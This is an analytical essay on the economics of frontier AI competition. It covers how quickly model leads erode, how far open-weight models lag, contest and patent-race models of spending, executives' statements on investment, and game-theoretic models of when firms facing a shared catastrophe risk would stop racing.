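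Neither calculation shows that the spending is irrational. Part of the research behind GPT-5 will help with later models, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and persuade investors to pay for the next one. A developer needs its whole series of models to pay off. Judging whether it will requires knowing how much of the developer's research budget goes into lasting knowledge, which no developer publishes.

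### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide a measure of how leads close that doesn't depend on OpenRouter's customers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model to reach a given score to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

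| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| LessWrong post | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong post | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones using its own index of many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task a model can handle. Its estimate of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The study by Zhang and colleagues fits these estimates. In the spring of 2026, the best open-weight model was 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier, which is about four and a half months of progress at 1.03 standard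 deviations a year.

The lag may be longer than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, the LessWrong post in the table, compares 17 tests and finds that the lag is nearly twice as long on tests with private questions, which are harder to prepare for.

The lag also shows no clear sign of shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months instead of four. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer that gives its model away may never see.

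Even ten months is a short time to earn back billions spent on a training run. A customer who can wait that long can usually match the performance of last year's best model without paying its developer.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower may be able to shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its own model on a leader's answers. Google charges $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that price, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150,000, far less than the cost of working out how to produce them.

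In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was much weaker than the OpenAI model, though, and researchers at Berkeley found later that year that models trained this way had copied ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge. Reasoning may be easier to copy. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, and found that this worked better than applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

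Developers' terms of service forbid rivals from copying their models this way. Developers can also show less of what a model does, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it hid the full reasoning of its o1 model, partly for competitive reasons. Even without these barriers, an imitator can't begin until it has access to the leader's model, and copying alone is unlikely to take it past the leader. The figures for the open-weight lag don't separate imitation from independent research, so they can't show how much longer leads would last if developers stopped the copying.

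### Changes at the top, and falling prices

The lead also changes hands quickly among the closed models. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Google retook first place on February 19, 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost it to OpenAI again two weeks later. These models were about a point apart, well within the index's margin of error, so the two companies are better described as level.

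Larger leads have narrowed too. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other developer's model when it came out in June. Artificial Analysis reported that by mid-July one other model was within three points of it and another was within one point, at about a third of the cost per task.

Google then went more than seven months without releasing a large new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led Epoch AI's index in February, but by the end of September it scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's next large model matched Astra immediately, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that another Google model, Carbon, took first place on October 28. Three weeks later, Carbon was behind three newer models, including Google's own Gemini 4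 Neon.

Some of the movement in scores between summer and autumn may come from changes to the tests, since Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new versions of the index in September and October. Small differences also mean little, as Carbon's score went from 59 in October to 60 in November. But Carbon's rise and fall both happened on version 5 of the index, and Google's 23-point gain is the difference between its old and new models on the same tests.

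Prices are falling as quickly as leads are closing. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of quality falls by 71 percent a year, so it halves in less than seven months. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and nearly all of the fall comes from new models that offer more for the same money. Neon, for example, costs 25 percent less per token than Carbon did three weeks earlier. Customers who want something good enough can pay far less than those who want the best. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows DeepSeek V4 Flash with an index score of 50 at about $0.028 per task, while higher-scoring models cost between $0.40 and $3.

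### Whether the race wastes money

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little from society's point of view, though the race might look wasteful if most of a model's value disappears within a year.

Their argument compares two effects of improving a model. The first is business stealing. Some of the developer's extra profit comes out of its rivals' profit, so it is a gain to the developer but not to society, and it encourages too much investment. The second is the benefit to customers beyond what they pay. The developer doesn't receive that benefit, so it invests too little. With three equal developers, the ratio of the first effect to the second is

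(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s) = (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74

Here s is one developer's share of the market, and s₀ is the share held by free services, small models and others outside the main competition. The benefit a developer fails to capture from an improvement is larger than the business it takes from rivals, so the improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer that pays for it.

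The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, that developers set prices without looking ahead to how rivals will react, and that customers choose as the demand model describes. Under other assumptions about prices and profit margins, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, but the conclusion stays the same. The paper also simulates a race in which two developers do respond to each other. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's yearly revenue, each developer releases four models a year. The best rate for society is six or twelve, depending on how sensitive customers are to price, and a cartel would choose three.

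The calculation counts only developers' profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing. It leaves out accidents, misuse and other harm to third parties. If those harms exceeded 17 percent of the developer's own gain, the result would reverse, so the finding gives readers who think frontier AI is dangerous little reason to change their minds. The result can also reverse in models where racing firms mostly duplicate each other's work.

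### Why short leads can raise spending

A short lead makes each release worth less, so it would be natural to expect developers to respond by spending less.

They may spend more, because stopping is also expensive. Suppose Alder has 27 percent of a market of constant size and earns $8 billion a year after paying to serve its customers. It spends $5 billion a year on new models, which is just enough to keep its share. This spending doesn't make Alder grow, but if Alder stopped, the formula implies that its share would fall to about 3 percent within a year. It would lose about $4.6 billion of earnings in the first year and $7.6 billion in the second, which together are more than the $10 billion it would save.

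Zhang and colleagues estimate that between $76 and $86 of every $100 spent on new versions replaces value that competition has destroyed. Developers could avoid much of this expense if they all stopped releasing new versions together, because each would then lose 41 percent of its share to free and open-weight alternatives in a year, instead of losing 87 percent. Alder can't limit its loss to 41 percent by stopping alone.

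More expensive models don't necessarily reduce total spending. In the simulated race, when the cost of a release rises from 0.6 to 4 percent of the market's yearly revenue, each developer cuts its releases from four a year to one and a half. But its yearly spending on releases rises from 2.4 to 6 percent of that revenue.

The pressure to keep spending depends on how far behind a developer is. In the same study, a rival's improvement makes a developer's own next improvement less valuable, and a developer that is 0.3 standard deviations behind, or about three and a half months of progress, invests almost nothing. Google and Meta, however, kept investing when they fell behind. Both had other businesses that could pay for catching up, and both may have valued being at the frontier for reasons beyond the sales of their next model.

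## Why one firm's spending can raise another's

Google and Meta may have kept investing because other firms were doing so. A popular explanation is that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if they all held back.

### Is racing best whatever rivals do?

Dasdan (2026) sets out the argument clearly in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. If a firm's rivals hold back, it can speed up, gain a decisive first-mover advantage and perhaps take the whole market. If they speed up, it must do the same or lose its place. Speeding up is the better choice either way, so every firm does it. Dasdan writes mainly about restraint for the sake of safety and calls the argument plausible without claiming to have established it in general, while people who apply it to budgets are usually less careful.

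When rivals hold back, a firm's incentive to speed up depends on what a lead is worth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead halves in 12 to 17 months, so a firm that speeds up alone will probably gain extra sales for a year or two but is unlikely to win the whole market. Those sales may be worth the extra spending, but the firm might be able to stay ahead quite cheaply while its rivals are spending little.

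The argument for speeding up is stronger when rivals are speeding up, because a developer that stopped improving its models while others continued would lose most of its market share within a year. But a firm can keep releasing models without matching its rivals' budgets, and Meta and Google both recovered after falling well behind. The argument also doesn't determine whether a firm should spend $150 billion or $220 billion.

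Whether one firm's spending raises another's can depend on the amounts involved. Suppose Alder and Birch each choose between spending $10 billion and $20 billion, and divide the market's future profit in proportion to what they spent. The table shows each firm's share of the profit minus its spending, in billions of dollars, for two sizes of market.

| | Future profit of 80 | Future profit of 40 |
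|---|---|---|
| Both spend 10 | 30 each | 10 each |
| Both spend 20 | 20 each | 0 each |
| Alder spends 20, Birch spends 10 | Alder 33.3, Birch 16.7 | Alder 6.7, Birch 3.3 |

If the future profit is above $60 billion, each firm does better by spending $20 billion than $10 billion, whatever the other does. Below that, each does better by spending $10 billion. With a future profit of $80 billion, the firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with $20 billion each when they could have had $30 billion each by both spending $10 billion. With a future profit of $40 billion, there is no dilemma.

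Even in the larger market, both firms spend $20 billion and stay at that level. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore explain why firms spend more than they would like, but not why their spending rises every year.

### When spending buys a chance of winning

Economists often study this kind of rivalry with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In a Tullock contest, a firm's chance of winning the prize is its share of everyone's spending. If Alder spends x, Birch spends y and the prize is V, Alder's expected profit is

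V × x / (x + y) − x

and the spending that makes this profit as large as possible is

x = √(V × y) − y

This is Alder's best reply to Birch. With a prize of 100, it takes these values:

| Birch spends | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's best reply | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

When Birch spends very little, Alder can be fairly sure of winning by spending very little too. As Birch spends more, Alder has reason to spend more as well. But once Birch spends more than a quarter of the prize's value, an extra dollar raises Alder's chance of winning so little that Alder does better to cut back.

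Two equal firms therefore spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25. If they spent 5 each, they would have the same chances and an expected profit of 45, so the contest is wasteful for them. But it doesn't escalate. If Birch raised its spending from 25 to 30, Alder's best reply would fall only slightly, from 25 to 24.8.

The firms may value the prize differently. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) includes a formula for this case. If two firms value the prize at V₁ and V₂, their total spending is T = 1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂), and a firm that values the prize at V spends T × (1 − T/V). If the prize is worth 100 to Alder and 25 to Birch, T is 20, so Alder spends 16 and Birch spends 4. Two firms that both valued the prize at 100 would spend 50 in total. Alder and Birch spend far less because Birch has little to gain from winning, so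 Alder faces little competition.

In this unequal contest, the two firms react to each other in opposite ways. If Birch raises its spending from 4 to 5, Alder's best reply rises from 16 to 17.4. If Alder raises its spending from 16 to 20, Birch's best reply falls from 4 to 2.4. Premise 3, that one firm's spending raises what its rivals gain by spending, therefore holds here only for Alder, the firm with more at stake.

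The idea that one firm's spending raises another's looks weaker when there are more firms. Four equal firms spend $18.75 each, or $75 in total, and if three of them together spend an extra $3, the fourth does best to cut its own spending by about $1. Economists call spending decisions "strategic substitutes" when more spending by one player weakens another's incentive to spend. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) cites a proof that an even stronger form of this property holds in Tullock contests with at least three players. AI has at least four very large spenders, so any explanation of how they might drive up each other's budgets has to include something the basic contest leaves out.

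### What would make spending rise

In this model, spending settles at a fixed level and rises only if something about the contest changes. The table lists four such changes for two firms competing for a prize of 100.

| Change | Each firm's spending before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The prize doubles to 200 | 25 | 50 |
| The contest becomes more decisive | 25 | 37.5 |
| The full cost of spending a dollar falls from $1.25 to $1 | 20 | 25 |
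| The weaker firm comes to value the prize at 100 instead of 25 | 16 and 4 | 25 and 25 |

Spending rises in proportion to the size of the prize. This gives firms a reason to watch each other that has little to do with winning, because a rival's budget may reflect its estimate of the prize. If Alder doubles its budget, Birch may suspect that Alder has seen evidence of a larger market and raise its own estimate. This could mislead both firms if Alder then takes Birch's higher spending as confirmation.

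A contest is more decisive when a small advantage in spending brings a large advantage in results. In the general version of the Tullock contest, Alder's chance of winning is x^r / (x^r + y^r), and a higher r makes the contest more decisive. If Alder spends 20 percent more than Birch, it wins 55 percent of the time when r is 1, 57 percent when r is 1.5, and 59 percent when r is 2. Two equal firms competing for a prize V each spend r × V/4, so at r = 2 their combined spending equals the prize and they expect no profit. If r rises further, one of them may do best to drop out because, as *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) explains, a firm will take part only if it doesn't expect a loss.

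It is hard to say how decisive the AI contest is. A little more training compute improves a model very slightly, which suggests a low r, but customers respond strongly to differences in capability, which suggests a higher one. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) considers a case in which returns rise exponentially with a model's skill, and concludes that firms have an incentive to overinvest just to stay ahead. Because that conclusion concerns the cost to firms, it is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding of too little investment if customers gain enough.

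The last row of the table matters most for AI, because it shows that closer rivals spend more. Total spending rises from 20 to 50 when the weaker firm becomes as strong as its rival. Several developers have caught up with OpenAI since 2023, so smaller leads may explain part of the growth in spending. However, each change in the table raises spending only once, so budgets will keep climbing only if the prize keeps growing or something else keeps changing.

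### Auctions where the loser pays

The most decisive contest is an all-pay auction. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts this auction, in which the player who makes the greatest effort is certain to win, with the Tullock contest. All players in the auction pay for their effort, whether they win or lose.

No fixed bid is safe in such an auction. If Birch knew that Alder would bid 40 for a prize of 100, it would bid 41, and Alder would then prefer to bid 42 or nothing. In equilibrium, two equal bidders each choose a bid at random from 0 to 100. Each bids 50 on average, so their combined bids average 100, the full value of the prize. The AI market would resemble this auction if every customer bought the best model, but in practice several developers sell models at the same time.

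The economist Martin Shubik described a more dangerous version in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay its own bid. Suppose Birch has bid $1 and Alder has bid 95 cents. Alder loses 95 cents if it stops, but only 5 cents if it bids $1.05 and Birch stops. So Alder may well raise its bid. Birch then faces the same choice, and the bidding can go far above a dollar.

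Bidders can keep raising each other even if they ignore the money they have already committed, although people often blame the escalation on an inability to let go of that money. Each raise costs Alder another 10 cents and wins a dollar if Birch quits, so it is worth making whenever Alder thinks Birch is more than 10 percent likely to quit. This is equally true when the bids have reached $5. The bidding continues because each side keeps expecting the other to give up soon.

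Bidders who know the limits of each other's money can avoid the escalation. In 1986 Barry O'Neill analyzed the auction for two bidders who have $2.50 each and bid in steps of 5 cents. A bidder who has bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to win the dollar, and so would raise to $2.50. The opponent can't beat that and gives up. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would raise to $1.55, so the first bidder offers 60 cents and the auction ends. AI companies don't know each other's limits this precisely, especially when investors can supply more money.

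A firm deciding whether to continue should ignore the money it has already spent and consider what it can still earn from the assets it owns. Suppose Alder has spent $30 billion on a data center, and training a model there would cost another $5 billion and bring in $8 billion. Alder should train the model because it would gain $3 billion, although it will never recover the $30 billion. It should not train the model if training would cost $10 billion, or if another company would pay $4 billion to use the data center instead.

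Being able to rent out the data center also makes AI less like Shubik's auction, in which a losing bid buys nothing. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing capacity for much more than Meta had paid for it. A firm that can resell what it doesn't need loses less by overspending, so it spends more. In the Tullock contest, if both firms could recover 20 cents of every dollar, each would spend about 31 instead of 25. Firms would be wrong to count on resale, however, if they were all likely to have spare capacity at the same time.

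### What patent races add

A Tullock contest does not account for time. Economists who study patent races include it, and find that a rival's effect on a firm's spending depends partly on when the firm has to pay.

Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that when firms pay for research at the start, each invests less as the number of rivals grows. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde found the opposite for firms that pay as they go and can stop when somebody wins. The following example shows how a rival can make a firm hurry. The prize is $100 billion, and the firm, Alder, can choose a fast or a slow research program. The rival takes two years on average.

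| | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 2 years | 4 years |
| Cost | $20 billion a year | $8 billion a year |
| Expected profit with no rival | $60 billion | $68 billion |
| Expected profit with one rival | $30 billion | $22.7 billion |

Without a rival, Alder saves money by going slowly. With one, the slow program wins only a third of the time, while the fast one wins half the time and runs for only a year on average before somebody finishes. (The example ignores interest, and each program is equally likely to succeed at any moment.)

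Now suppose Alder has to pay for everything at the start, and the fast program costs $12 billion more. Against one rival, going fast raises Alder's chance of winning from 33 to 50 percent, which is worth $16.7 billion. Against four such rivals, it raises the chance from 11 to 20 percent, which is worth $8.9 billion, so Alder chooses the slow program.

AI companies pay in both ways. Salaries and short rentals of computing power are costs they can stop paying. Chips and data centers are up-front costs, and long contracts like Anthropic's with Microsoft are in effect up-front too. More rivals could therefore make a developer hire faster but more reluctant to build data centers. Most of the spending that has doubled is up-front, so Loury's result applies better to it.

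Incumbents have an extra reason to respond to a challenger because they have existing profits to protect. Gilbert and Newbery argued on this basis that an incumbent would outbid an entrant for a patent. But in 1983 Jennifer Reinganum pointed out that when research is uncertain, an incumbent may invest less than a challenger, because its new product would partly replace profits it already earns. Meta may have this incentive to invest less. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta wants its AI agents to shop for people, which could disrupt the advertising business that pays for the agents.

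A firm that is far behind may give up. In 1985 Christopher Harris and John Vickers analyzed races in which firms advance step by step towards a prize. Suppose Alder and Birch are racing for a prize of $100 billion, and Alder needs another $40 billion of work to win while Birch needs another $70 billion. Birch would make a profit if Alder stopped, but Alder can always afford to stay ahead. Birch expects this and drops out. Alder can then finish at a comfortable pace, so heavy spending happens only while the two are close.

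This probably hasn't happened more often in AI because each new generation of models gives lagging developers a chance to jump ahead, as Google did in October 2026. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, models a race in which the same possibility keeps followers competing.

A rush to be first can also use up the gain from being first. Suppose the first firm to build a new kind of data center earns $10 billion more than the second, but each year it builds too early wastes $4 billion. If Alder plans to build at the ideal time, Birch can win by building slightly earlier, and Alder can then plan to be earlier still. They stop when one builds two and a half years too early, because the waste then equals the $10 billion gain. Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proved a result of this kind for two firms in 1985. They also showed that it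 doesn't always hold for more than two firms, and that two firms may both wait if the gain from going first is small enough. The argument for rushing therefore depends on Premise 1, that being first brings a lasting advantage.

### What executives say about underinvesting

The best-known statement comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on an earnings call in July 2024. An analyst suggested that the industry might have built too much AI capacity by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Sherwood News. NZ Herald also quotes him warning of the downside of not investing "to be in the front". Google's capital expenditure that quarter was about $13 billion, one-fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

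Other executives have since made similar statements. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025). On Meta's July 2026 call, finance chief Susan Li told analysts that the industry had historically "underbuilt" for AI. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, defended its plans in October by saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026).

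All of these statements could be true of a company with no rivals. Suppose Alder loses $1 on each unit of computing capacity it builds but doesn't need, and $4 in profit on each unit it needs but doesn't have. Alder should build until its chance of running short falls to 20 percent. It will usually have some capacity left over, and it can truthfully tell its investors that underinvesting is the larger risk. Rivals matter only if they make a shortage more expensive, for example because customers who leave don't come back.

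Some executives do mention competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that because companies are competing with each other, and with authoritarian countries, "there's kind of a lot of pressure to push things". Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects this and other remarks. In one from September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was worried about the world's plans to build computing capacity but not about OpenAI's. His position would make sense in a contest, where each firm's budget can be the best reply to the others' budgets even when the total is too high for all of them.

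Executives have reason to defend their budgets because they often speak to investors who doubt the spending. Lake reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its spending forecast in July. Digital Journal's *Wall Street tech rout deepens on doubts over AI spending* (2026) describes how Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signaled in October that they would keep spending heavily despite investors' impatience. But investors sometimes want more spending. Semafor reported in July that Tesla's shareholders were worried it wasn't spending enough on AI.

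At least one finance chief privately took the risk of overinvesting seriously. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Li, Meta's finance chief, warned that failure of the company's AI plan would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta's public plans reflect some of that caution. Li told analysts in July that the company was maximizing its capacity for 2026 and 2027, but for 2028 it was securing land and power first and would decide whether to buy chips later. She also expected Meta's existing apps to have uses for the capacity even if its models weren't at the frontier. This flexibility would be less useful to a company determined to match its rivals at any price.

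### Do budgets respond to rivals' budgets?

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much one AI company's budget responds to another's. Such an estimate would need an event that changes one company's spending without directly affecting the others'. The late delivery of capacity to Microsoft in 2026 is a possible example. If Microsoft spent less only because a supplier was late, and Google then cut its own plans, that would be some evidence of a response. A shortage that delayed deliveries to everyone would not help, because it could affect Google's spending directly.

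Investors have behaved as if the firms' budgets were linked. When Alphabet raised its spending forecast in July, shares in Meta and Amazon each fell by about 3.5 percent, and Calcalist attributes the market's reaction to concern that other technology giants would follow. But Microsoft's shares barely moved, and the falls may have had other causes, such as fear that a stronger Google would take business from Meta and Amazon, or that chips would become more expensive for everyone.

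Meta reported a week later. It raised the bottom of its range for 2026 from $125 billion to $130 billion and left the top at $145 billion. This may not have been a response to Google's increase, since companies usually plan data centers much more than a week ahead, and if it was, it was a weak one. Meta had made a larger increase in April, raising both ends of the range by $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the same day Alphabet announced its results, so Meta can't have been reacting to those figures. It could have been reacting to what it already knew of its rivals' plans, or to customer demand and the rising price of memory.

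The four largest spenders' forecasts didn't move together in October, though they probably would have if the companies closely copied each other. But annual forecasts change little so late in the year, so the plans for 2027 will be a better test.

Spending to keep up with a rival can be sensible even when it appears to earn nothing. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls cloud companies' capital expenditure partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. To pay for itself, an investment needs yearly revenue of at least

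spending / useful life + running costs + cost of capital

For example, suppose a company buys $60 billion of equipment that lasts six years, costs $10 billion a year to run and ties up money at 10 percent interest. To break even, it needs $26 billion a year, made up of $10 billion for depreciation, $10 billion for running costs and $6 billion for interest. Suppose the equipment brings in $6 billion a year of new revenue and keeps $22 billion a year that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The company's sales grow by only $6 billion, so the investment appears to lose $20 billion a year, but the company is $2 billion a year better off than if it hadn't invested. If its rivals invested for the same reason, each may have spent $60 billion to stay roughly where it was. Premise 3 could be true in this way, but outsiders can't easily check because no company publishes the sales it would have lost.

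### Why Apple could hold back

Apple, one of the world's richest technology companies, hasn't joined the race in the same way. Its capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in the financial year ending in September 2025. Meta spent $19.4 billion in the last three months of that year alone, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 510 large American companies between 2016 and 2025. It found that the technology sector's surge in capital expenditure came from fewer than six companies over two years. It also used an AI model to score how deeply each company had adopted AI, based on annual reports. Since 2023, every company in the "Magnificent Seven" group of very large technology companies except Apple has received the top score. The scores measure how companies use AI, so they are only indirect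 evidence about spending, but they fit the common view that Apple has lagged behind.

Apple buys AI models from one of its rivals instead of matching their budgets. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. Press reports before the deal put the price at about $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what Google spends on data centers. Apple can pay so little because Google has competitors that would also like to supply the iPhone.

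The Tullock contest suggests why staying out could be Apple's best reply. When two firms are already spending 50 between them on a prize of 100, a third firm's first dollar gives it about a one-in-fifty chance of winning, so the dollar is worth spending only if that firm values the prize at more than 50. Four equal firms would spend 75 in total, and a fifth would have to value the prize at more than 75 to join them. Apple's reason to stay out therefore grows stronger as its rivals spend more. Owning the best model is also probably worth less to Apple than to Google or Amazon, because Apple earns most of its money from devices and doesn't rent out data centers.

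Meta faced the same rivals and made the opposite choice. Its apps reach people largely through phones that Apple and Google control, and Wallace describes Meta's AI spending as an attempt to stop depending on other companies' platforms. When an analyst asked in July whether Meta could use open-weight models instead of building its own, Zuckerberg said they weren't as good as frontier models and that relying on other companies was risky. He wanted Meta to have "sovereignty" over its models. This gives Meta a reason to spend that doesn't depend on how much its rivals spend, so a large budget is poor evidence that a company is responding to its rivals' spending.

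Apple's choice shows that a rich technology company doesn't have to match its rivals' spending to survive, at least for a few years. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no phones to sell if their models fall behind. Apple is also taking a risk. If people come to do most things through an AI agent, the make of phone may matter less to them, and Apple will be relying on a supplier that also makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor. But Apple could still afford to try what Meta did, though it would now pay much more for memory chips.

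## Whether competition forces cautious firms to keep racing

Apple could hold back because it has phones to sell, but the heads of several AI developers say they would also like to slow down, for the sake of safety, and that competition prevents it. At Davos in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this "would be better for the world", but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask when such firms would stop.

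A firm that spends too much on frontier AI can lose its own money, as in an ordinary contest, but by pushing ahead it may also cause a disaster that ruins its rivals. All of the firms therefore have some reason to hold back.

### Racing when everyone shares the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. Suppose two teams, Alder and Birch, have skill levels of 0.7 and 0.5, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If Alder chose a precaution level of 0.5, Birch could choose 0.29 and win. Alder can be sure of winning only if its precaution level is no higher than 0.2, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. In this model, the danger can grow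 with the number of teams, and also when teams know more about each other's skill.

That last finding seems to favor secrecy. But the teams choose only once, so they can't respond to anything they see.

Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they go on earning from what they have built. A firm keeps going as long as

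proportional gain in its profit from advancing > disaster rate

If another year of progress would raise a firm's profit by 50 percent, the firm keeps racing at a disaster rate of 40 percent a year but stops at 60 percent.

One of the paper's examples shows how much competition can matter, if its numbers are read as continuous yearly rates. Progress raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year because a better product is worth more, and by another 50 percent when the firms are level because the firm also takes customers from its rival. The disaster rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year. After about three and a half years it reaches 80 percent, the total gain from advancing. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent.

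If the two firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop much earlier. Neither takes customers from the other when both advance, so they gain only 30 percent a year. The disaster rate passes that level after one year, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22 percent. But, as in the trap that Hassabis and Amodei describe, if Alder stopped alone at that point, Birch would carry on, because the customers it could win would be worth more than the risk.

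Competition doesn't prevent Alder and Birch from stopping, but they stop dangerously late. At three and a half years, Alder can end the race by stopping, without a contract. Birch could still pull ahead, but the extra profit would no longer justify the risk, so it stops too once it sees that Alder has. Alder knows this. The firms may also stop at different times before then, but in every equilibrium the last firm stops no earlier than about 1.9 years, when the chance of a disaster is already 44 percent.

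### Slow news and distrust

This good outcome depends on Birch noticing that Alder has stopped. If Birch takes time to notice, Alder falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger Birch creates.

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the disaster rate is 100 percent a year, so a disaster takes one year on average. Each firm's future profits are worth ten times its current yearly profit if both firms stop at once, but only about 1.2 times if both race until the end. The difference is so large that Alder would gain by stopping first unless Birch took more than 15 years on average to notice. With a longer delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. Even then, both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium.

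Distrust does more damage. Suppose news takes two years to arrive on average, and each firm fears that the other will keep racing whatever happens. The paper's formulas then give the following outcomes.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9–17% | The firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms become likelier to stop as trust rises |

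If each firm puts the chance at 50 percent, two willing firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

Better monitoring can discourage a firm from stopping first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for proof. If there is an 8 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, stopping at once is an equilibrium when the average delay in learning this is above about 2.3 years or under seven months, but not in between.

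I wouldn't apply these encouragingly low thresholds directly to AI companies. They are low partly because the danger in the example is enormous and both firms know exactly how large it is. Real executives disagree about the danger. A rival that believes the disaster rate is 1 percent will keep going, and a more worried firm can't easily tell it from one that would never stop.

The result also changes if existing models stay dangerous after development stops. A firm then compares its gain in profit with the increase in danger, because it faces the existing danger either way. A high but constant danger therefore gives no firm a reason to stop, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as having "nothing left to lose".

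### What one month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how large a benefit a racing developer would need before it accepted a month's delay. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to use for research on more capable models. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. If the developers use half their compute for this research, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Gan takes those two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A slower race gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

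A racing developer accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan sets κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. "Danger" here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly disaster rates.

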